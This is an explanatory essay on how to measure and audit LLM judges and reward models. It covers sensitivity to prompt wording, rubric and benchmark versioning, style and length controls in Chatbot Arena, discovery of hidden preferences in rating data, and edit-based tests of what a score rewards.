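JudgeSense measures how often a judge changes its decision when the instructions change only in wording. For example, one prompt asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another whether it is "accurate". The researchers gave each of 25 judges both wordings and repeated them to see how often the judge would have changed its decision anyway. The measure is

change = agreement between wordings − agreement when the same wording is repeated

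Claude Haiku gave the same coherence rating under both wordings 79.2% of the time, compared with 99.8% when the same wording was repeated, so rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points. The table shows the average drop across judges, excluding cases where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

| Decision | Possible answers | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent is this summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
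| Is this statement correct? | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which response is better? | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A or B | 3.4 points |

Much of the larger loss for coherence comes from its five-point scale. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. In most of the original disagreements, the ratings differed by only one point on the scale. Helpfulness scores from 1 to 5 are therefore likely to be more sensitive to wording than choices between two answers.

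The loss for choosing the better response is small and may not matter in practice. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated two points as the smallest loss that would matter. Once they allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and factual correctness were clearly above that threshold. They did not independently verify that the prompts in each pair called for exactly the same judgement, so some of the changes could be reasonable responses to a slight difference in meaning.

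Subasic and colleagues tested a prompt closer to a helpfulness rubric, which asks for a score from 1 to 10 based on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Average agreement across five wordings was only 0.28, while people who used reworded instructions in the same study reached 0.80 across its tasks. This comparison somewhat understates the judges' consistency, because this kind of kappa treats a 7 and an 8 as complete disagreement, and a ten-point scale leaves more room for near misses.

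Rankings can stay the same even when scores are unstable. On one set of conversations, all five wordings of the general-quality prompt ranked four chatbots in the same order. But when judges scored the correctness of answers to factual questions, models changed rank in 43% of the comparisons between wordings. Each ranking used only 100 answers per model at a time, so models with similar scores could easily switch places.

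Language may matter as well. When Sunkavalli reworded the essay rubrics, the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed more in English (0.56). This correlation is the share of judge pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed. Eleven judges form 55 pairs, so about 3 reversed in Portuguese and about 12 in English. The English order may have changed more partly because the judges' scores were close together. On one set of English essays, the average scores of nine of the eleven judges fell within a range equal to 7% of the scale, so a small shift could change their order.

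*When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rubric edits that pass validation on one dataset can still shift a judge's preferences on another. A team should therefore treat even a minor rewording as a new version until it has compared the old and new scores on the kinds of questions it cares about.

A frozen version can also contain several wordings. Subasic and colleagues found that the average score from five prompts correlated with human scores at 0.54 or 0.55 on three datasets, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the default prompt alone. They didn't test five repeats of a single prompt, so the benefit may come as much from repeated scoring as from different wordings. Requiring more than half the prompts to agree gave higher correlations but left some answers without a score, probably the hardest ones to judge.

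### What happened when τ²-bench changed its criteria

New criteria can reorder old results. In a November 2026 audit, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu re-graded saved runs from τ²-bench ("tau-squared-bench"), which tests AI agents on customer-service tasks. Liu did not rerun the agents, so every change in the results came from the grading.

Release 1.0.0 of the benchmark changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its release notes listed the fixes without a warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved results, 77 switched between pass and fail, in both directions. The models' overall scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

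Those 77 results are just under 10% of the 800 total. If every task had the same number of saved results, the 14 edited tasks account for 224 of them, and about a third of those changed.

The maintainers handled a change to the banking tasks better in a later release. They announced that scores would not be comparable and published tables of the results before and after the change. Liu found no result that went from pass to fail, but 4 of the 136 pairs of submissions still changed order, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A correction that only raises scores can reorder a leaderboard because some models gain more from it than others.

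Re-grading can also produce wrong scores without an obvious error. For four files of telecom results, the re-grading command misidentified the type of agent and left out tools that the simulated customer had used, and scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings about individual steps but still reported a final score. Liu recommends that a re-grade list every changed result and stop if too many of the replayed steps fail to match the original run.

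These were agents completing tasks, not chatbots rated for helpfulness, so the size of the changes may not carry over. The practical lesson still applies to helpfulness scores, which should be reported with the rubric's version number. A team that re-scores old answers should publish both sets of scores.

### How to separate a better model from a new rubric

In this invented example, a team scores model A with version 1 of its rubric and later scores model B with version 2. The averages are on a five-point scale.

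| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.60 | 3.80 |
| Model B | Not scored | 3.85 |

A chart of the published scores would show a gain from 3.60 to 3.85, or 0.25 points. To find out how much of this comes from the rubric, the team scores model A's saved answers again with version 2. They now average 3.80, so the gain breaks down as

3.85 − 3.60 = (3.80 − 3.60) + (3.85 − 3.80) = 0.20 + 0.05

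The new rubric version accounts for 0.20 points of the apparent gain, and the difference between the models for only 0.05. The team has to use A's original answers to the same questions, because new answers would add another source of change.

Even the remaining 0.05 could be due to chance. Suppose the team compares the models on 400 questions, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1 point across questions. The standard error is then 1/√400, or 0.05, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.15.

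If version 1 still works, the team should score model B with it too. Suppose B gets 3.75. Version 2 then adds 0.20 to A's score but only 0.10 to B's, so B's lead shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05. Version 2 may give more credit to something A does more often, such as writing short answers, since a uniform increase in leniency would have raised both scores equally. Subtracting 0.20 from every version 2 score would leave B's lead at 0.05, so the team should report both gaps and read the answers whose scores changed most.

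### Scheduled re-scoring

A team can detect many changes in a judge by having it score the same saved answers every month. Sunkavalli tested this method on the five changes of judge from the essay audit. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five, each with a probability of at least 86%. Detecting the smallest change, a drop of 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays.

The test compares each essay's old and new scores:

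*t* = average change / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of essays and *s* is the standard deviation of the changes. A *t* above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If *s* is 47 points, the lowest that Sunkavalli found, the size of *t* for a 19-point drop is about 1.8 with 20 essays and 4.0 with 100. The more the changes vary between essays, the larger *s* is and the more essays the team needs.

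The sample size should depend on the smallest change that would affect a decision. A team choosing between chatbots whose scores differ by 0.05 points needs far more answers than one that only wants to detect a large drop in scores.

Frequent checks also cause false alarms. In Sunkavalli's test, about 5% of comparisons with no real change triggered an alarm. If a team runs 12 independent monthly checks at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The team can use a stricter threshold or confirm each alarm with a second sample before changing anything.

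Once the team knows the judge has changed, it can either start a new version or correct the scores. Sunkavalli estimated a separate correction for each version of Claude Sonnet from 100 human-scored essays, which reduced the false 133-point decline to 0.1 points on average. A single correction was typically off by about 7 points. Because the correction is a fixed offset, it would not remove a new preference, such as one for long answers. To detect such preferences, the team can include short, long, plain and formatted answers and some refusals in the fixed sample, and check the average score change for each group.

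### The case against freezing

Some good criteria emerge only after people have seen what models do, so an early freeze can lock in a poor rubric. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a column of totals to a sales spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas, while another pastes in the same totals as plain numbers, which won't update if the sales figures change. A rubric that checks only the totals gives both full marks, and its writer might not notice the gap without comparing the two.

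RubricCraft looks for such differences between attempts and revises the criteria. If the attempts were saved, it then grades them again. In a test on 259 spreadsheet tasks, attempts from three AI models led to changes in 29 rubrics. Reviewer agents examined 19 changes that a single attempt had not prompted and judged 11 of them improvements, four neutral and four harmful. One kind of harmful change accepted a mistake that all three models had made. Revising a rubric in response to attempts can therefore improve it or lower its standard to whatever current models do.

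This objection is more about when to freeze a rubric than whether to freeze it. RubricCraft itself freezes and hashes each rubric once it passes its checks. A team can explore criteria on one set of answers, freeze the resulting rubric, and use it to score a different set.

The second objection is that old criteria stop separating good models once every answer meets them. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an adaptive alternative, tested mainly by training a small model to write video scripts. For each request, the model wrote eight scripts and a judge scored them against a list of criteria. If all eight got full marks on a criterion, that criterion added the same amount to every script's reward. The model learned nothing from it, because the training method uses only the differences in reward within each group.

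RARE replaces up to three of these criteria at a time and keeps the rest. In one case, all eight scripts included the elements the user had asked for. A new criterion checked whether the story's events had a coherent explanation. A script that explained its ghost as a fear of failure, without accounting for the supernatural events, dropped from full marks to zero.

The best version of RARE, which wrote new criteria around flaws in the current scripts, averaged 75.80 out of 100, compared with 71.98 for training with a fixed rubric for each request. Human readers preferred its scripts in 38 of 60 pairs and the fixed-rubric scripts in 13, with no clear winner in the other nine. But two other adaptive methods did worse than fixed rubrics in the same tests, so changing the criteria doesn't help by itself.

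Tian and colleagues measured all these gains with the same twelve metrics for every model. A developer can freeze the rubric that tracks progress, so that a score means the same thing next month, and still adapt the one used for training. The training rubric has to change because it must distinguish between the answers the model is currently writing.

Evaluators should also be slower to drop a criterion that every answer meets. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that a safety requirement can still be useful when all attempts satisfy it. If every answer gives the correct emergency number, checking the number can't distinguish between today's models, but it will detect a future model that gets it wrong.

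The third objection is the hardest to avoid, because a team can't freeze a judge that its provider switches off. During Sunkavalli's audit, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English essays. OpenAI is due to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4.1 and two versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead. For preview models, it may give two weeks' notice.

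A team can instead run a judge with downloadable weights on its own computers. This keeps the model available, though changes in software or hardware could still affect its scores. A stronger hosted judge might also be more accurate.

### Numbered revisions with overlapping scores

Developers can meet all three objections by releasing numbered revisions and scoring some of the same models under the old and new versions. Terminal-Bench did this when version 2.1 corrected 28 of its 89 tasks. It reported results for the same agent and model combinations under versions 2.0 and 2.1, and most scores improved. The largest gain, 12.1%, was for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Someone who saw only a 2.0 score for one agent and a 2.1 score for another could have mistaken the effect of the corrections for a difference in ability.

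If the new version measures something substantially different, no conversion will make the scores comparable. τ²-bench now keeps results from versions 1 and 2 on separate tabs, with a warning against comparing them.

Comparisons between rubric versions also become less precise when a team has to chain several overlaps together. If each link has a standard error of 0.05 points and the errors are independent, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 0.05 × √4, or 0.10 points. The team can avoid this build-up by scoring the oldest model's saved answers directly with the newest version, so it should keep those answers as well as their scores. It also needs to score the new model with the old judge before that judge is shut down, because afterwards it can add scores only from the new judge.

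## How can existing ratings reveal hidden preferences?

A team that keeps its old answers and scores can also search them, without collecting new ones, for preferences that its rubric was not meant to reward. The simplest test is whether surface features alone can predict the scores. Harder tests estimate how much each feature counts, check whether two scores measure different things, or look for preferences that nobody has identified in advance.

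### Predicting ratings from surface features

In the simplest test, a developer records surface features of each answer, such as its length, punctuation and number of headings. The developer then trains a small statistical model to predict which of two answers the rater preferred, using only those features. The model is trained on some of the questions and tested on the rest.

Chen and colleagues used this method to predict about two-thirds of MT-Bench's human votes in their August 2026 study of judge validity. They ran the test on five public datasets that researchers use to check judges and reward models. Four of the datasets consist of pairs of answers.

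| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How each pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How each pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How each pair was built | 54.7% |

All four results were better than those from the same test with shuffled labels. In the fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, each answer has its own rating, and surface features predicted these ratings only slightly better than chance. The predictor also used short strings of characters, which can carry traces of content, so its predictions may have depended partly on meaning.

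RM-Bench probably did best because it compares answers written in three styles, in every combination, so style barely predicts which answer is right.

RewardBench shows how correcting for length can create a bias toward short answers. According to Chen and colleagues, its builders tried to remove the advantage of long answers by keeping the preferred answer no longer than the rejected one. In the released data, the preferred answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs, so always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. A reward model that favours brevity will therefore score higher on RewardBench than it should. Some of the short answers may in fact be better, since the benchmark includes safety questions and a good refusal can be much shorter than a harmful answer.

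Chen and colleagues argue that developers whose judge compares pairs should run the test on pairs. The preferred answer to every question in a dataset can be the longer one without being any particular length. Suppose the preferred answers to two questions have 60 and 600 words, and the rejected ones have 40 and 400. The longer answer is preferred in each pair, but length predicts preference poorly across all four answers. The argument is sound, but the study's own figures show little of this effect. When the predictor is given both answers, agreement beyond chance rises only from 0.30 to 0.35 on MT-Bench and falls from 0.30 to 0.25 on RewardBench.

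### Why agreement with these labels is weak evidence

A predictor that sees only surface features matches 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, so a new judge that matched 70% would be only 2.6 percentage points better. Chen and colleagues propose reporting a dataset's "validation power", which is how well humans agree with the labels minus how well a surface predictor does. Zheng and colleagues' experts agreed with each other on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons, which leaves about 14 percentage points in which a judge can show that it uses more than surface features. This figure is rough because the two percentages may come from different sets of votes.

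GPT-4's 85% agreement is well above the surface predictor's, so GPT-4 must have used something else. That could have been accuracy, but it could also have been tone or confidence, which the predictor measured poorly.

Chen and colleagues had expected human votes to be harder to predict than labels that depend on how a pair was built. The predictor was right 99.6% of the time on one dataset with labels that depend on how the pair was built. But MT-Bench's human votes were easier to predict than the labels in either version of RewardBench. The researchers can't tell whether voters preferred length itself.

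The useful cues also differ between datasets. Only two of the 20 possible transfers from one dataset to another had compatible labels, and in both the predictor did much worse than on its training data. A developer should therefore run the test on their own ratings instead of relying on a published figure.

### Adding style to a Bradley–Terry model

A surface predictor can show that style and ratings are linked, but not how a ranking would look with style held constant. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains how Chatbot Arena's style control estimates this. It adds four style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

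P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

As before, s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. Each *z* is the difference between their answers in one feature (length, lists, headers or bold text), and each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. The difference is relative:

*z* = (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

Twenty extra tokens therefore produce a normalized length difference of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60), but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020). LMSYS then rescales each feature so that 1 means a difference of one standard deviation, which makes the weights comparable.

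| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Suppose two equally strong models, A and B, give answers with the same formatting, but A's is one standard deviation longer. The strengths cancel out, so A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or 56.2%. The same difference in lists instead of length would give A only a 50.8% chance.

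The weight on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the model includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists probably arose because lists appear in longer answers. In the French Compar:IA votes, however, formatting still predicted wins after a similar adjustment. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, compared with about 2% here.

The controls moved some models a long way in the overall ranking.

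| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five models had shared sixth place, so fairly small changes in strength could separate them by many ranks. Llama's rise on hard prompts was also small, from fourth to third, and its overall rank did not change.

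Style control includes each chatbot's strength in its formula, so it mostly measures whether the same chatbot wins more often when its answer is longer. A simple comparison would wrongly attribute the best chatbots' wins to length if those chatbots also wrote the longest answers. But a chatbot's longer answers may also be its better ones. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

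### Other controls and Arena's current practice

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to a judge's verdicts. The judge compares a chatbot's answers with a baseline model's, and a statistical model estimates how often the chatbot would win if the two answers were equally long. Its length term, which LMSYS quotes for comparison, is

tanh((length_A − length_B) / σ)

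where σ is the standard deviation of the length differences and tanh is a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. The table compares the two terms, with σ set to 400 tokens as an invented value. The columns use different units, so only the pattern within each one matters.

| Lengths of A and B (tokens) | Arena's term, before rescaling | AlpacaEval's term |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
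| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 and 200 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 1,800 and 200 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

AlpacaEval's term has the same value for a 20-token difference whether the answers are short or long, and nearly the same value for differences of 800 and 1,600 tokens. Neither term can describe raters who like some extra length but dislike a lot of it, because each keeps rising as one answer gets longer than the other.

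Style control now seems to be Arena's usual setting for chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site made ordinary Bradley–Terry the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there. This implies that style control is the default elsewhere.

Arena has also extended the method beyond style. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias in May. Correcting for position is easy to justify, since an answer's position doesn't affect how helpful it is. The case for correcting for company is less clear, because an answer that fits better with the earlier conversation may be more useful.

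When LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emoji to the style features it controlled for, Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Someone who thinks warmth is part of good help could reasonably prefer the ranking without the added controls.

### Do the helpfulness and style scores measure different things?

If a rater scores helpfulness and style separately, a developer can check whether the two scores measure different qualities. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a good measure needs evidence of both convergent validity, meaning that different ways of measuring the same quality agree, and discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different qualities don't agree too closely.

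The multitrait–multimethod matrix test puts all the correlations between the scores in one table. In an invented example, people and a judge each score the same answers for helpfulness and style.

| | Human helpfulness | Human style | Judge helpfulness | Judge style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness | – | | | |
| Human style | .40 | – | | |
| Judge helpfulness | .55 | .52 | – | |
| Judge style | .50 | .60 | .90 | – |

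The judge's helpfulness score correlates much more strongly with its own style score (.90) than with human helpfulness ratings (.55). It shares 81% of its variance with the style score (.90²) and only 30% with human helpfulness (.55²). The .55 is slightly higher than the correlation between human helpfulness and judge style (.50) or between human style and judge helpfulness (.52), as it should be. A developer who checked only whether the judge agreed with people about helpfulness might be satisfied with .55 and miss how closely the judge's two scores track each other.

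The judge's style score alone accounts for 25% of the variance in human helpfulness ratings. Adding the judge's helpfulness score raises this to only 30%.

Helpfulness and style scores could correlate because the more useful answers in this set are also better presented. We can check this explanation against human ratings of the same answers, where the two scores correlate at only .40. If the human scores had also correlated at .90, the answers might not have varied enough to separate the two qualities.

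Random error is another possible explanation, because noisy human scores lower the agreement between people and the judge. A standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. If it is .60 for human helpfulness and .90 for judge helpfulness, the corrected agreement is

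.55 / √(.60 × .90) = .75

That is still lower than .90. If the judge's style score also has a reliability of .90, the same correction raises the correlation between the judge's two scores to 1.00, which would mean that they measure the same thing apart from random error.

The matrix doesn't show which score affects the other. The judge might rate helpfulness higher because the layout is tidy, or it might rate style higher because the answer is useful. Counting headings can help separate these explanations, because the count doesn't depend on the judge's overall impression of the answer. If the judge's helpfulness scores rise with the number of headings and the human scores don't, layout is probably affecting how the judge scores helpfulness.

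The test needs at least two kinds of rater. For example, it can't show why helpfulness and correctness are so closely correlated in HelpSteer2 without a second set of scores for the same answers. Schematic adherence has a similar limit, because it compares a judge's overall verdicts only with that judge's own dimension scores.

### Searching for preferences that nobody has named

Style control and the matrix both require someone to list in advance what to measure. Asking raters what they value is not a reliable way to complete that list, because the priorities that PRISM's participants stated did not predict how much they rewarded length.

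Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let a computer propose the features. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference with a few features from a list of 32. A typical pair uses four.
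3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask it to describe what the answers differ in. Then check on other pairs that the description picks out the same feature, and discard it if it doesn't.
4. Estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

They applied this to seven preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

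| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists or bold text | +19 points |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
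| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

The refusals in Arena were often correct responses to toxic requests, but voters usually chose the unsafe alternative. Anthropic's annotators had the opposite preference on violent and illegal requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets under the name "helpfulness" will therefore train a model on conflicting standards for a good answer.

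To test whether the feature could help clean the data, Movva and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the Arena pairs where it was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the right answer to safety questions 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Training after the swap raised this to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other kinds of question. Using the swapped votes for the leaderboard also moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points.

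The annotators who seemed to dislike sustainability were probably penalising irrelevant content. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A political preference also seems a less likely explanation because about three-quarters of those annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A developer should therefore read the answers behind a feature before acting on its label.

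The method also can't detect a preference for a feature that never varies. If every answer in a dataset has headings, the ratings can't show whether people like headings. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers, which came from 21 models, differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers, which came from one model instructed to express diverse values, differed more in content. If the method finds no preference for formatting in a dataset, the answers may all have been formatted similarly.

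On average, the features captured 67% of the improvement over chance that a reward model achieved on the same data. The unexplained third could include real quality as well as further hidden preferences. For 60% of people's written explanations in Community Alignment, at least one of the pair's four active features matched the explanation, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

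In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) looked for features in the text without using people's choices between answers. A language model compared each text with five others and suggested ways it differed. The researchers removed duplicates and rare features, then kept the remaining features that best helped another language model predict the original text. They then trained a simple model to predict people's preferences from these features.

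| Features | Accuracy on Anthropic's data | Accuracy on Reddit data |
|---|---|---|
| 14 written by experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| 14 found automatically | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 found automatically | 68.1% | 67.9% |

The automatic search therefore needed more features to do about as well as the experts on Anthropic's data and slightly better on Reddit's. It drew its features from 1,000 preferred answers in each dataset, so it could have missed faults that appear mainly in rejected answers.

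Testing many features will also turn up patterns that are due only to chance. If none of 32 features affects the ratings and the team uses the usual 5% threshold, it should still expect one or two to look significant. The team can guard against this by searching for patterns in half of its ratings and checking whether they hold in the other half.

Even a preference that appears in a small part of the data is worth finding. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers for 5% of the prompts in two stages of a chatbot's training data to display a trait such as overconfidence or cheerfulness. In the second stage, they also marked those answers as preferred. These changes were enough for the chatbot to pick up each trait they tested.

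### When a correction removes real help

All these tests rely on correlations in answers that differ in many ways at once. Suppose model X's answers are always one standard deviation longer than model Y's, with the same formatting, and X wins 60% of their contests. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a total advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Subtracting Arena's length weight of 0.249 leaves 0.156, so X's adjusted chance of winning is about 54%.

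The 54% is the fairer figure if the extra words are padding, but the 60% is fairer if they are useful detail that Y left out. The votes would look the same in both cases.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a leaderboard similar to Arena, illustrates this problem. Besides length and formatting, it controls for loading time, because users tended to prefer slower answers. Scale AI suspects that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought. When it controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from joint second to seventh. But that version is slower because it reasons before it answers, and Claude models with extended thinking did better on difficult questions. The control may therefore have removed some credit for better reasoning along with any unearned credit for the wait.

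The reverse error is to mistake unmeasured quality for a style preference. If correct solutions to maths problems more often show their steps in a numbered list, and nobody has recorded which solutions are correct, a regression will attribute the effect of correctness to the lists. Movva and colleagues left out objective questions partly because correctness might determine the ratings and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The same error could still affect results from their other data, because an answer about travel or health can also be wrong.

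A developer can use existing data to rule out some explanations for raters' preferences. For example, if experts marked both answers correct in 400 pairs and raters still chose the longer one in 62% of them, a difference in accuracy probably isn't the reason. The longer answers could still be more complete or easier to follow, and ruling that out would require data on those qualities too.

A reward model trained on the ratings could learn to reward length in inaccurate answers too. A developer may therefore want to remove the correlation between length and score, even when the raters were right.

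Testing whether length itself changes a rating requires changing the length while keeping the rest of the answer the same. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

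## How can edited responses reveal what a score rewards?

The filler tests and the comparison of prose and markdown each changed one property of an answer and kept the rest the same, so any preference for one version must come from that property or from chance.

A full test needs both edits that shouldn't change the score and edits that should. Padding shouldn't change it, because padding doesn't affect how well an answer serves most requests, but deleting an essential step from a recipe should lower it.

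### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues define a measure for each kind of edit in their study of judge validity:

*S* = irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged / all irrelevant edits

*R* = relevant edits that change the verdict / all relevant edits

*S* is the judge's invariance and *R* is its sensitivity. If a judge keeps its verdict after 90 of 100 irrelevant edits and changes it after 60 of 100 relevant ones, *S* is 0.90 and *R* is 0.60.

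A judge that gives every answer a 4 never changes its verdict, so it has a perfect *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0. A developer who tested only padding, formatting and tone would conclude that this judge was free of bias. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1. Averaging the two measures gives both of these useless judges 0.5, so developers should report *S* and *R* separately.

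Most studies of judge bias measure only invariance. Chen and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that tested sensitivity, but *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) had tested both. It used 2,400 altered versions of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The changes in 516 of them should not have affected the score, while the rest introduced a fault, such as a wrong number, a missing fact or a failure to do everything the user asked. On average, five widely used judges missed the fault more than half the time. Some judges described the error in their explanation but did not lower the score.

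### How much judges miss

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues tested seven judges in four domains on judging whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Relevant edits strengthened the claim, for example by changing "some" to "all" or deleting "may". Irrelevant edits changed the sentence's formatting, formality or word order.

Three human annotators decided which edits were relevant. If a language model had decided, the study might only have shown whether two models missed the same differences. The annotators compared the versions without knowing which was the original, and said whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. The researchers kept an edit only if a majority agreed that it had the intended effect, which left 246 relevant edits and 96 irrelevant ones.

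A judge can look sensitive just because it changes its verdict easily. To make the comparison fair, the researchers asked every judge for a graded score and set the cut-off between verdicts so that each judge's *S* was at least 0.90. On average, *S* was 0.945 and *R* was 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes in meaning.

| Judge | Invariance (*S*) | Sensitivity (*R*) | Same grade when asked again |
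|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 97% |

Llama 4 Scout was very consistent but detected fewer than one in ten of the changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive of the seven models, although it often gave the same sentence different grades. Random variation can't explain most of its sensitivity, because its verdict changed after only 8% of the irrelevant edits.

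The method also works for helpfulness, but the average of 0.319 may not apply there, because many of these edits changed only a word or two and a missing step in a recipe may be easier to detect. The results for individual edits are more useful. The judges detected a stronger quantifier, such as "all", 44.5% of the time, but a deleted hedge only 21.0% of the time. If helpfulness judges have the same weakness, changing "may help" to "helps" in a medical answer will often leave its score unchanged.

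### Why automatic rewriting misleads

Editing hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to change only one property of each answer. The model usually changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change.

One test measured whether a reward model scored film reviews differently if they began with a vowel, which should not matter. The researchers added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these, which began "It wsa great to see smoe", received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, but the typos almost certainly caused the difference.

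RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) solves this by rewriting the text twice and comparing the rewards of the two rewrites. GPT-4o rewrote the first rewrite to begin with a vowel again, producing "It was great to see some". The typos did not come back and the reward stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is zero, which is correct.

The estimator is

effect of the property = average of [reward(*y*₁) − reward(*y*₀)]

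where *y*₁ has the property, *y*₀ lacks it, and both have been through the rewriter. To measure the effect of length on a long answer, for example, the rewriter shortens it to make *y*₀ and then lengthens that version to make *y*₁. For a short answer, it lengthens first and then shortens. The original's reward does not appear in the formula.

Reber and colleagues added typos to reviews that began with a vowel. As they put typos in more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it. They also tested several leading reward models of the time. Simply comparing the rewards of longer and shorter answers gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did, so much of the apparent length bias may have come from other differences between the answers. One of the models was designed to correct several biases in another, including a bias towards length.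 By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than the simple comparison suggested.

The method is also cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### When two rewrites are not enough

RATE correctly estimates a property's effect on the reward if the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if they affect the reward by the same amount whether or not the property is present. The first condition may fail because models seem better at adding a property than removing it. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a GPT-5-mini judge gave direct rewrites an average quality score of 9.38 out of 10 when they added a property and 7.97 when they removed one. If a shortened answer keeps some of its padding, the two versions differ less than they should, and RATE will underestimate the effect of padding.

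The result also depends on how the rewriter interprets its instructions. A model told to make an answer longer may add a useful example, and the estimate will then include the value of that example. Some requests make no sense, such as changing the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o make that change and then reverse it, the question ended up asking whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

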